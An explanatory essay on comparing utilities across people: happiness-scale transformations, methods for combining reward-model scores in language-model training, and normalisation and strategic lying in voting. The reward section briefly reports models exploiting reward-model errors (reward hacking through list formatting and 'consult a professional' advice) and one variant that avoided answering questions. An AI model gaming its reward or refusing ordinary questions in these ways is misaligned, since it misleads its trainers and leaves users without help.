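*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this makes it practically impossible to say which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose people can answer "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The first group's average is certain to be higher only if nobody in it gives the lowest answer, nobody in the second group gives the highest, and the first group's share of "very happy" answers is at least as large as the second group's share of "pretty happy" answers. This is stricter than comparing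 sorted lists, because each answer covers a range of feelings. A few people who answer "not too happy" might be so miserable that they drag down their whole group's average.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) in each group. Bond and Lang show that this isn't enough unless both groups have exactly the same variance. Take a group with mean μ and variance σ², and replace each person's happiness H with exp(cH), where c is positive. This increasing function stretches the top of the scale, and the group's new mean is

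exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The new mean depends on the variance as well as the old mean, so a less happy group with a larger variance can end up with the higher mean. Suppose the means are 0.6 and 0.5 and the variances are 1 and 1.2. The groups tie when c is 1, and the order reverses when c is larger. A c of 1 is not extreme, since it puts each group's mean at about the 70th percentile of its transformed happiness, and mean income in the United States is at the 74th percentile. If the happier group has the larger variance, a mirror-image function that stretches the bottom of the scale reverses the order.

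In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine well-known findings, including ones on marriage, children, disability and age. None met the strict condition, and such transformations could reverse the usual results.

One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that richer people within a country are happier but average happiness doesn't rise as the country grows richer. In American data from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but the variance of happiness also fell. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a c of about 0.68 is enough to make the relationship between income and average happiness positive, though it becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only when c reaches 2.25.

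Somebody might stretch the bottom of the scale because they think the survey compresses differences between unhappy people, or because they think improving the lives of unhappy people matters more. Bond and Lang allow for both when they write that the conclusions depend on beliefs about how happiness is distributed or on the social welfare function one adopts. Only disputes about how happiness is distributed are about measurement. Two people who agree on exactly how happy everyone is could still disagree about whether American life improved, if one is a prioritarian and the other isn't.

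All these calculations assume that both groups use the same reporting function. Bond and Lang could test this where a survey had at least four possible answers, by assuming that some rescaling makes happiness normally distributed. They rejected the hypothesis of a shared function every time. If each group has its own unknown function, we return to the case of separate curves, and comparisons of averages between groups are even less justified.

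### How curved would the scale have to be?

Fabian and colleagues (2024) note that different assumptions about the gaps between answers can reverse many results, but not all. The economists Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik showed that a reversal is possible only when an effect is positive at some parts of the scale and negative at others. For example, if losing a job makes people less likely to answer above a cut-off, whichever two neighbouring answers the cut-off falls between, then no increasing transformation of the answers can reverse the finding that unemployment is bad for life satisfaction. This is another form of the sorted-list test.

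Liu and Netzer use response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so these times help show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Other economists compare medians instead, because an increasing transformation doesn't change who is in the middle. Medians are sound for comparing typical people, but they don't reflect how much anyone gains or loses, so they can't replace a sum.

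Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ask instead how curved a scale would have to be before a result changed. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers by its largest possible value. The result, which they call the cost of a transformation, is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

To find out which costs are realistic, researchers asked people in Britain and the United States to place sliders on a line to show how they had interpreted the distances between the answers from 0 to 10. The sliders started in random positions, with an average cost of about 0.3. The researchers also compared the results with those from other methods.

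| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Placing sliders | 0.17 |
| Stating the size of each gap | 0.12 |
| Comparing ordinary answers with those of people told to use equal gaps | 0.12 |
| Rating one's height from 0 to 10, then giving the actual height | 0.14 |
| Doing the same for weight | 0.17 to 0.24 |

The agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but each has a weakness. A person asked to arrange sliders may space them neatly even if they didn't think about the gaps when they answered the original question. The height and weight ratings avoid this problem, but they are relevant only if people use a life satisfaction scale in the same way as a height scale.

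Using these figures to judge which transformations are plausible, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that a plausible one could reverse about 25% of published results on well-being in leading economics journals. Allowing any increasing transformation raised the share to about 60%. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less vulnerable. So Bond and Lang are right that the order of the answers doesn't by itself establish most of these findings, but many reversals need a transformation that doesn't seem to match how people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that regression results were almost the same whether people rated their life satisfaction on a continuous scale or chose one of a few answers, which suggests that hidden variation within each answer matters less than Bond and Lang feared.

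An example shows why the relative sizes of effects were less robust than their direction. Suppose losing a job reduces the share of people above 3 by 10 percentage points and the share above 7 by 4 points, while doubling someone's income raises these shares by 5 and 4 points. If those are the only two cuts, the harm of losing a job equals the benefit of between one and two doublings of income. The exact number depends on how much of the scale's length we assign to each cut. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even plausible curves changed the trade-off between unemployment and income substantially.

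A decision between two people can be even more fragile. On an eleven-point scale, squaring the numbers has a cost of about 0.19, close to the average found with the sliders, and it was enough to make M lose. M stops winning once Ann's numbers are raised to the power 1.34, which has a cost of only about 0.09. People may space their answers unevenly in ways that follow neither curve. Differences in spacing seem largely unrelated to people's other characteristics, so they may partly cancel out in a large survey, but with only Ann and Ben there are no other people whose differences could offset theirs.

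## Transforming learned rewards before they are combined

Developers of AI language models also have to choose multipliers and curves. They often train a language model on scores from reward models, separate models that predict which answers people will prefer. One reward model might score helpfulness and another harmlessness, and developers usually add the scores, perhaps with weights. As with Ann's and Ben's utilities, the sum depends on how they transform each score first.

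### What the unit of a learned reward measures

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. People read a prompt x (a user's request) and two answers to it, y₁ and y₂, and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula relates their choices to a reward r:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the choices people made. If people pick one answer over another 73% of the time, the preferred answer's reward is 1 unit higher under this formula. The difference is 2 units at 88% and 4 units at 98%.

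This fixes the unit, because doubling every reward would make the predicted percentages wrong, but the zero can still vary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that we can add one constant to all the rewards for one prompt, and a different constant for another prompt, without changing any prediction.

Rewards with a fixed unit still aren't on a common scale, because the unit depends on how consistently people answer. Suppose one group shares Ann's preferences, another shares Ben's, and both care equally about the result. Ann's group picks A over B 98.2% of the time, but Ben's group picks B over A only 88.1% of the time because its members are tired and sometimes click the wrong option. If the other comparisons follow the same pattern, the fitted rewards are as follows, with each group's worst option set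 to 0.

| Option | Ann's group | Ben's group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| M | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A has the highest sum, although M would win if both groups were equally consistent. Tiredness has reduced Ben's relative weight r to 0.5. Even a much smaller difference between the groups would have made A win, since A wins whenever Ben's group picks B over A less than about 96% of the time.

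We can't tell from the comparisons alone whether members of Ben's group answered less consistently because they were careless or because the options mattered less to them. In the second case, the smaller scale would be right. It's also possible that each member is perfectly consistent, with 12% of them always choosing A. The formula would give the same rewards in all three cases.

Adding raw rewards in effect counts every just noticeable difference equally, as Edgeworth proposed. At the usual 75% standard, one such difference is about 1.1 units of reward.

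### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Wang and colleagues derive a curve from what they think training should achieve. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The argument then has three steps:

- The goal is a model that produces the answers the original model would have given, but only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each answer's original probability by its probability of being good, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.
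- Training maximises the average utility u, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is a known result that the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(u/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty.
- When γ is 1, the two multipliers match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. (For other values of γ, the goal uses that probability raised to the power 1/γ.)

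The result is the log-sigmoid-centred transformation:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Subtracting the reference reward also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would otherwise determine where on the curve an answer falls.

The curve is almost straight well below the reference and almost flat well above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw rewards and γ equal to 1, training multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by about 10. With transformed rewards, it multiplies that ratio by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two such answers, and that the reward model probably can't reliably distinguish them.

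With several criteria, adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every criterion. For example, an answer that beats the references for two criteria 90% of the time each has an 81% chance of being good on both. Another answer that beats them 45% and 99% of the time has the same total raw reward, but only about a 45% chance of being good on both.

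Applying the transformation to the two groups' rewards can restore the compromise M, but only for some choices of reference. The table shows the product of the two probabilities.

| Reference | A | M | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst option | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.44 | M |
| M for both | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.07 | M |
| Each group's favourite | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.009 | A |

If the favourites are used as references, nothing is above the bend in the curve, so the result resembles the plain sum and the more consistent group wins again. The reference works much like the default outcome in Nash's rule, which also multiplies. Wang and colleagues note that the reference takes the place of a weight. If we lower it for one criterion, answers reach the flat part of that criterion's curve sooner, and training concentrates on the other criterion.

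To train on harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's answers to the prompt. When they combined the two, they chose lower references for helpfulness, partly to match the weights that had worked best with raw rewards. So the formula has a clear meaning once somebody has chosen the references, but the derivation doesn't determine which ones to choose.

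The independence assumption is also demanding, because it requires that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a judge finds the answer helpful has no bearing on whether a judge finds it harmless. Wang and colleagues explain that some assumption like this is unavoidable, because separate rewards don't show how often both judgements are favourable. For instance, when M is the reference, it has a 50% chance of being good for each group. Independence makes the probability that it is good for both 25%, but it could be anything from 0 to 50%.

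They tested the transformation on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, both by training a small language model and by picking the best of up to 191 sampled answers. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both criteria. The sum of transformed rewards produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. With a weak penalty, training on raw rewards eventually made the answers worse, because the model exploited errors in the reward models. In separate tests with one reward at a time, the model trained on raw rewards learned to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a professional, and the transformation made both less common. Both parts of the formula were necessary, since centring alone changed nothing and the log-sigmoid curve with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than raw rewards.

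The derivation depends on what the reward values mean. These results support it, because the transformed sum produced more answers that were good on both criteria. They can't show that this is the right goal, because the test measured the same thing the transformation is designed to increase. An answer that was far more helpful than the median but slightly less harmless counted as a failure. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

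### The Inada transformation

Before this work, researchers who trained simple agents on several objectives had already used curves that give priority to the lowest score. They replaced each objective's value x with −e⁻ˣ before adding. Values of −3 and 3 then total about −20, while two values of 0 total −2, although both pairs sum to 0 without the transformation. This method is called a soft maximin, because the worst value dominates the sum without entirely determining it. The degree of softness depends on the unit. If we multiply every value by ten, almost nothing but the worst value matters. Later versions used ln(x + 1) for positive values so that large gains would still count.

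Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied a similar curve to language models. They named it after the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe the utility of consuming a good. More is always better, but each extra unit adds less. The benefit of an extra unit approaches zero as consumption grows, and it becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero. Their transformation is

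T(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

T(r) = [(r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) if r > τ

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory reward, β sets how heavily to penalise rewards below τ, and γ (unrelated to the training penalty above) sets how quickly further gains above τ lose value. When γ is 1, the second line becomes ln(r − τ + 1). After trying a small grid of values, Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. A harmlessness reward of 3 then becomes 1.39, and one of −3 becomes −6. Before the transformation, an answer with 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness tied with one that scored 0 on both, but its total is now −3.

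The link with economics is loose, since the slope below the threshold is a constant β instead of rising without limit. The fixed threshold is a more serious problem, because pairwise comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point for each prompt. A harmlessness reward of 0 can therefore mean a safe answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a threshold found by experiment as more principled than one that depends on the prompt, but the Bradley-Terry formula suggests that the prompt-dependent threshold is more principled.

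A test of the method used an automatic judge to compare a model trained this way with one trained on the plain sum. In a workshop version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2026) identify the judge as Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter language model, and report the same main results. Excluding ties, the judge rated the new model's answers more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Because 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it rated the new model more harmless in about a third of them and the plain-sum model more harmless in about a ninth.

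It isn't clear that the logarithm caused the improvement. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed it and kept only the double penalty for low rewards, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, which average almost the same as with the logarithm. Choosing between the two versions requires deciding how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness, which is the question the transformation was supposed to help with. Keeping the logarithm without the double penalty was clearly worse, because the model avoided answering questions and its win rate for helpfulness fell to 7%.

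A result in an appendix to the 2025 version casts more doubt on the comparison. One setting, with β = 1, γ = 0 and τ = −3, only adds 3 to every helpfulness reward. This shouldn't change which responses have the higher summed reward, yet the model trained with it also had win rates of 75% and 52% on the test questions, and adding 5 instead gave 47% and 57%. Chance differences between training runs, or side effects of the constant on training, can therefore change win rates by as much as the reported improvement.

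The support for this curve comes from an analogy with economics and from these results, since no part of the curve depends on what one unit of reward means. The experiments used a model with only 2 billion parameters, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave open whether larger models would benefit.

### Standardising each reward or only their sum

Much of the work published in 2026 uses affine transformations instead. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from 2024 in which the model samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

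When there are several rewards, developers usually add them first and then standardise the total. Standardising is an affine transformation, so it can't change the order of the answers. If a model sampled our five options as one group and received the two groups' rewards, A would still come first. As *Decomposer* (2026) notes, rewards that vary a lot can dominate the total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order by standardising each reward within the group before adding them. They then standardise the sum across all the prompts in the batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Within one group, this is variance normalisation, so it again puts B first among our five options, however careless Ben's group was.

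The order of the steps can also erase a difference between answers. Suppose a model samples four answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for having the right format.

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Sum | Advantage if we add first | Advantage if we standardise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
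| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

If we add the rewards first, the correct answer in the wrong format gets the same advantage as the wrong answers in the right format. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that answers with equal weighted sums always get the same advantage. Standardising first gives the correct answer a larger advantage, because only one answer in four is correct while half have the right format, and the rarer success has the smaller standard deviation. If correct answers had been common and correct formatting rare, a well-formatted wrong answer would have come out ahead. The difference therefore reflects which success is currently rarer, not which matters more. If the developers meant a point for format to be worth a point for correctness, nothing was lost by treating the answers alike.

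Liu and colleagues are more concerned with differences between prompts. Suppose there are two answers to each prompt, and one of them always fails on both rewards. Adding the rewards before standardising gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it succeeds on one reward or on both. Standardising each reward first gives it 0.71 for one success and 1.41 for two, which they consider a more accurate signal. But their method can erase differences too. In their example, three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and they claim that their method preserves the distinction. Each reward produces non-zero advantages, but these cancel exactly when we add them.

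Their argument is about how many distinct advantages a method can produce. It doesn't address how much each reward should matter, so the case for GDPO depends mainly on its results. In a task that required calling software tools, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. Because both scores were higher with GDPO, calling this an improvement doesn't require a common scale. In mathematics, GDPO's answers exceeded the length limit less often, but for two larger models they were slightly less accurate on some tests. Whether that is better overall depends on how much brevity matters relative to accuracy.

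The mathematics experiments also showed that changing the weights can have little effect. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a difficult competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more answers exceeded the limit. Transforming the two rewards separately could not do the same, because the value of a short answer now depends on whether it is correct.

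Another team's comparison is less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models of four sizes to write code. GDPO's average score on four tests was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. GDPO may have helped less here because the seven rewards all ran from 0 to 1 and had deliberately chosen weights, which left less for standardisation to correct.

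Standardising within each group also resets the scale for every prompt, so a group of answers that barely differ can have as much effect as one with large differences. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this by using a fixed scale. Before training, its developers sampled many answers from the starting model and calculated one mean and one standard deviation for each reward. They had to combine rubric scores of 0 or 1 with the unbounded scores of a reward model, and they wanted a scale that wouldn't fluctuate as the model changed during training. A fixed scale also lets prompts with more at stake count for more.

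Other methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) reports that when rewards had equal weights in the tool-calling task, correctness levelled off quickly while format kept changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) multiplies each standardised reward by a factor that depends on how far the model has mastered it, and becomes GDPO when all the factors are 1. Such weights may speed up learning, but a skill the model has mastered can still matter more than one it hasn't.

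Hu and colleagues do not change the developers' weights. CorrGRPO subtracts the mean from the plain sum of rewards, as GRPO does, but then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so the answers keep the order they have under GRPO, and only the influence of one prompt relative to another changes. A reward with large numbers still dominates the sum. Doubling every reward also doubles the advantages, which GRPO's own divisor would have prevented.

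CorrGRPO had the highest average coding score at all four sizes, 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points above the better of the other two methods, though it didn't score highest on every test. If the improvement is real, it comes from how strongly the model learns from each prompt. We can't use it to work out how many points for speed should make up for a point lost on correctness, because Hu and colleagues had already decided that when they set the weights.

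## Whether unchosen options and false reports may change the scale

When developers standardise rewards within a group of sampled answers, the scale depends on which answers the model happened to produce, including answers nobody would want. Options X and Y likewise affect the scales for Ann and Ben. B dominates both options, so neither could win, but including them raises Ben's weight under some methods, such as variance normalisation, and lowers it under mean-min.

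### Copies and new extremes

Suppose the options are flats, and X and Y are identical and on the same corridor. Removing Y from the list doesn't reduce what Ann or Ben can get, since X is still available. The table shows how Ben's relative weight r and the choice depend on which flats are on the list.

| What is equalised | All five options | Without Y | Without X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1, M | 1, M | 1, M |
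| Standard deviation | 1.28, B | 1.18, M | 1, M |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.24, B | 1.16, M | 1, M |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1.48, B | 1.48, B | 1, M |
| Best minus mean | 1.41, B | 1.26, B | 1, M |
| Mean minus worst | 0.61, A | 0.76, A | 1, M |

Under variance normalisation, the choice between B and M depends on whether the list mentions the same flat once or twice. Whoever writes the list could exploit this. We could make identical options share the weight of one, but then somebody has to decide which options are identical. If Y is one floor higher than X, it isn't obvious whether Y should count as a second option.

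Copies can't affect range normalisation, because they never move a function's best or worst value, but a new extreme can. Suppose we add W, under which somebody whips Ben. Ann likes W no better than B, and for Ben, W is as far below A as B is above A. His range doubles, r falls to 0.5, and A wins. Ben gets his worst flat because he hates being whipped, although nobody was ever going to choose W. Under variance normalisation, W lowers r from 1.28 to 0.61, and A wins again.

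Some extremes aren't even possible. Suppose Ann wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, and this matters to her as much as the gap between A and B. Nobody can change the number of stars, so she makes the same choices as before. But if the scale covers every conceivable outcome, her range doubles, r rises to 2, and B wins. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong avoids this by taking the range over the policies an agent can follow. The stars then add the same amount to every policy, so they don't affect the range. The whipping still does, because it is something the agent could do.

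There is an argument for letting W count, but it doesn't support a scale that changes when W is added or removed. Dhillon and Mertens argue that we can judge the strength of a preference only by comparing it with others. If so, Ben's view of W shows that the gap between two flats is small by his standards. But his view of W is the same whether or not W is on today's list, so if it is good evidence about the strength of his preferences, we should always use it.

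### Removing dominated options first

One remedy is to delete every dominated option before setting the scale. This removes X, Y and W and leaves r at 1 under all the methods in the table. Ecoffet and Lehman note that it would also have removed the "doomsday" action that distorted their agent's choices, but they doubt the approach generalises to more complicated cases.

The doubt is justified, because if Ann's utility for X and Y rises from 0 to 0.01, B no longer dominates them and both go back on the list. Variance normalisation then gives an r of 1.27 and selects B. We could fix this by also deleting options that a lottery dominates. A 99% chance of B with a 1% chance of A is as good as X for Ann and far better for Ben, so we would delete X. Another post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, considers the similar step of dropping any strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of others. Once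 we delete the options dominated by lotteries, those left are exactly the ones that have the highest sum for some positive r. This seems a reasonable test of whether an option should influence r at all.

Even so, an option can pass the test without being chosen. Suppose D gives Ann 1.01, slightly more than A, and gives Ben −1. Nothing dominates D, because it is Ann's favourite. Under range normalisation, D lowers r to about 0.5, and A beats M, B and D. If Ann's utility for D were 0.99 instead, A would dominate it, r would return to 1, and M would win. A change of 0.02 in Ann's utility for D therefore changes the winner, even though D loses in both cases.

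Deleting dominated options also fails if we do it across all the decisions a person might face. For Sophie, who was unsure whether lying is always wrong, a utopia reached without a lie would be the best option on both theories. It dominates every option except equally perfect ones, so the options left would all have the same utility on each theory, and neither theory would have a range to scale. We would have to delete dominated options separately within each decision, but setting the scale decision by decision has its own problems.

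### Narrow and broad normalisation

A narrow method sets the scale separately for each decision, using only the options available there. A broad method sets it once for all the decisions a person might face. Lockhart's principle is narrow, and *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every narrow statistical method can produce cycles. The proof uses three options and three theories:

| Theory | Credence | P | Q | R |
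|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| T₂ | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T₃ | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method amounts to a vote weighted by credence, as Lockhart's principle does. T₁ and T₃ prefer Q to P, so Q wins by 0.7 to 0.3. T₁ and T₂ prefer R to Q, so R wins by 0.7 to 0.3. T₂ and T₃ prefer P to R, so P wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Someone using such a method could start with R, pay a small fee to swap it for P, pay again to swap P for Q, and pay a third time to get R back. If we instead set the scale once over all three options, the totals are 0.9 for P, 1.0 for Q and 1.1 for R. R then ranks above Q, and Q above P, whichever options are on offer.

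The cycle also shows why no narrow method can ignore unchosen options. Suppose a method picks R when all three are available. Removing Q shouldn't change the choice, but P then beats R. Likewise, if the method picks P, removing R makes Q win, and if it picks Q, removing P makes R win. Armstrong reports a general version of this result: a normalisation that respects the Pareto condition and has no dictator can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives. All such normalisations therefore depend on unchosen options, not just those that use the range or the variance, and the most we can ask is that the dependence be sensible.

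In one respect, letting unchosen options affect the scale is more sensible with a broad method, because once Ann and Ben have fixed r, nobody can change it by adding a copy of X or a threat of whipping to today's list. The argument that Ben's view of W is evidence about his other preferences also fits a broad scale much better than a narrow one.

Someone still has to decide which options the broad scale covers. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects the set of all conceivable options, partly because on many moral views the value of an option depends on what else is available. Saving one person might be admirable when the alternative is saving nobody but wrong when the alternative is saving two. In that case the option has no single value to put on the scale. A reader of Armstrong's work worried instead that someone could rig the scale by including impossible outcomes that are extreme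 under one theory and nearly neutral under another. The same reader saw a possible reply, that people who don't yet know what is possible need a scale that won't change when they find out. This reply is convincing for someone choosing a plan in advance, but less so for Ann and Ben, who already know which flats are available.

### Armstrong's comparison of five methods

Armstrong, working with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, tested five normalisations for three properties. The first is that a utility function and its negative should get the same scale, so that a person who wants the exact opposite of what Ann wants has as much influence as she does. The second is that adding copies of existing policies should not change the scale. The third is that learning something nobody cares about before deciding, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, should not change it either.

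| What is equalised | Same scale for a function and its negative | Unaffected by copies | Unaffected by irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

To see how irrelevant information can matter, suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben choose between two films or two dinners. Only Ann cares about the film and only Ben cares about the dinner, and each values the preferred option at 1 and the other at 0. A policy names a film and a dinner, so each person's expected utility is either 0 or 0.5. The two variances are equal, and r is 1.

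Now suppose that before choosing a film they see whether their tickets are red or blue. The two colours are equally likely, and nobody cares which they get. A policy can now name one film for red tickets and another for blue, so Ann's possible expected utilities become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Her variance halves because two of the four policies give her the better film only half the time, and r falls to 0.71. If they used this scale to choose a flat, they would pick A instead of M. Her range is still 0.5, so r doesn't change under range normalisation.

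Armstrong calls this a big worry, because the world is full of irrelevant details and we would have to account for all of them. The objection applies if we take the variance over whole policies, but not if we average the variance over the separate decisions, as *Statistical normalization methods* proposes. The colour of the tickets then splits the film decision into two decisions that are each half as likely, and the average stays the same. Ecoffet and Lehman average over separate states in the same way. That leaves the copies as the main formal objection to variance normalisation.

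Range normalisation is the only one of the five methods that passes all three tests. This surprised Armstrong, who describes it as the dumbest of the five. He remains uneasy about it because he sees no reason why the worst possible policy should matter to an agent that will never follow it, and he thinks letting it matter could invite extortion. At the time he still preferred max-mean (best minus mean), despite its poor results in the table.

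The tests also leave out some things that matter, such as how far a single outlier can affect the scale and whether an agent can estimate the scale in practice. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that an agent often can't list all its policies to find the best and worst, and that an opponent might exploit the attempt. The agent could, however, estimate a variance from a random sample. The range would compare less well if the tests covered these two properties.

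### False reports under range normalisation

All of these comparisons assume that the reports are honest. If Ann knows Ben's numbers and how the rule works, she may do better by lying. Under variance normalisation with all five options, honest reports lead to B, which is worth nothing to her. If she reports 80 for M instead of 55, M's score rises to 3.53, B's stays at 3.16, and they choose M. Any report for M from about 59 upwards would also lead them to choose M.

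Ben can retaliate by reporting that M is worth 0 to him, which makes B win again. If Ann then reports 100 for M, 0 for B and 50 for everything else, M wins again. X and Y now both score higher than B, although B is better than either for Ben and no worse for Ann.

Under range normalisation, neither Ann nor Ben can gain by lying in this example. If both report honestly, they get M. Ann can't put A ahead of B, because B always gets at least 1 from Ben and A never gets more than 1 from her. At best she can make A and B tie, and breaking the tie with a coin toss would be worth 0.5 to her, less than M. The same is true for Ben.

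In a larger group, people can gain by lying. Suppose six people have Ann's preferences and five have Ben's. If everyone is honest, M scores 6.05, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so M, the compromise, narrowly wins. If the six instead report 0 for M, the five can respond by reporting 1 for it, but this only raises its total to 5, and A wins. Everyone is then using only the two ends of the scale, which turns the vote into approval voting, where each voter either approves or rejects each option.

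A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a voter's influence is small, so that at most one contest is likely to be close. Let uᵢ be the voter's true utility for option i, sᵢ the reported one, and kᵢⱼ a measure of how likely i and j are to be nearly tied for first place. The voter's expected gain from the report is proportional to the sum, over all pairs of options, of

kᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

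The first difference measures how far the report puts i ahead of j, and the second measures how much the voter gains if i wins instead of j. This sum is linear in each sᵢ, so if raising a score a little helps, raising it all the way to 1 helps more. Unless a score makes no difference, the voter does best by setting it to 0 or 1.

Reading people's preferences directly instead of asking for them wouldn't entirely remove the problem. People would still gain influence by making their preferences more extreme, so that they really did love A and regard everything else as equally worthless.

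### When variance normalisation rewards honesty

Variance normalisation penalises this kind of exaggeration, because pushing scores to the ends of the scale increases their variance, and the rule then divides by a larger number. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that the method resists strategic distortion, in a certain sense, when a function doesn't "know" what the others are. (Armstrong adds that he didn't fully understand the point.)

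The same sum helps to explain this. If every contest is equally likely to be close, all the kᵢⱼ are equal and the sum is proportional to the covariance between the reported and true utilities. Among all reports with a given variance, an affine transformation of the truth has the highest covariance, so the voter can't do better than to be honest.

If options have different weights in the variance, honest reporting is the best strategy when each kᵢⱼ is proportional to the product of the two options' weights. Everyone therefore has to agree about which outcomes are likely, and the rule has to use those beliefs to calculate the variance. Ann's lie worked because she knew Ben's numbers and could see that the contest was between M and B.

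Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, has warned that voters in real elections don't share such beliefs, and that variance normalisation then encourages an especially bad kind of strategic voting. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each believe that only A and B can win. To have the most influence on that contest, Ann should put A at 1, B at 0 and everything else at 0.5, because middling scores keep the variance low. This makes the standardised gap between A and B 28% larger than in her honest report. Ben should do the same with A and B swapped. When we add up these reports, all five options tie, so X or Y might win by accident.

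Under range normalisation, the same beliefs would give these voters no reason to lie about M, X or Y, since those scores don't affect the contest between A and B. Their honest scores would then show that M was the best compromise. Range normalisation therefore seems safer when people have different or mistaken beliefs about who can win. Variance normalisation has the advantage when voters have no idea what others want.

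### What no rule can prevent

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that if at least three options can win and the rule leaves nothing to chance, then either one member is a dictator or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting. This holds whether the rule asks for scores or rankings.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that liars can also sometimes exploit any bargaining rule with Pareto-optimal outcomes, given a few other assumptions. This includes rules that calculate the default from the reported utilities before applying Nash's product. Ann can exploit Nash's rule even when the default is fixed at (0, 0). If she reports 46 for M instead of 55, the rule selects a lottery with about a 93% chance of M and a 7% chance of A. Her true expected utility rises from 0.55 to 0.58, while Ben's falls from 0.55 to 0.51.

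Armstrong's argument builds on an earlier picture proof, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, which assumes that a rule treats people symmetrically when their reports are symmetrical. One reader objected that a lie breaks the symmetry, so the outcome need not be symmetrical. Another replied that the rule can use only the reported numbers, which may already contain lies. The reply seems right, since lying would not be a problem for a rule that could distinguish true symmetry from false.

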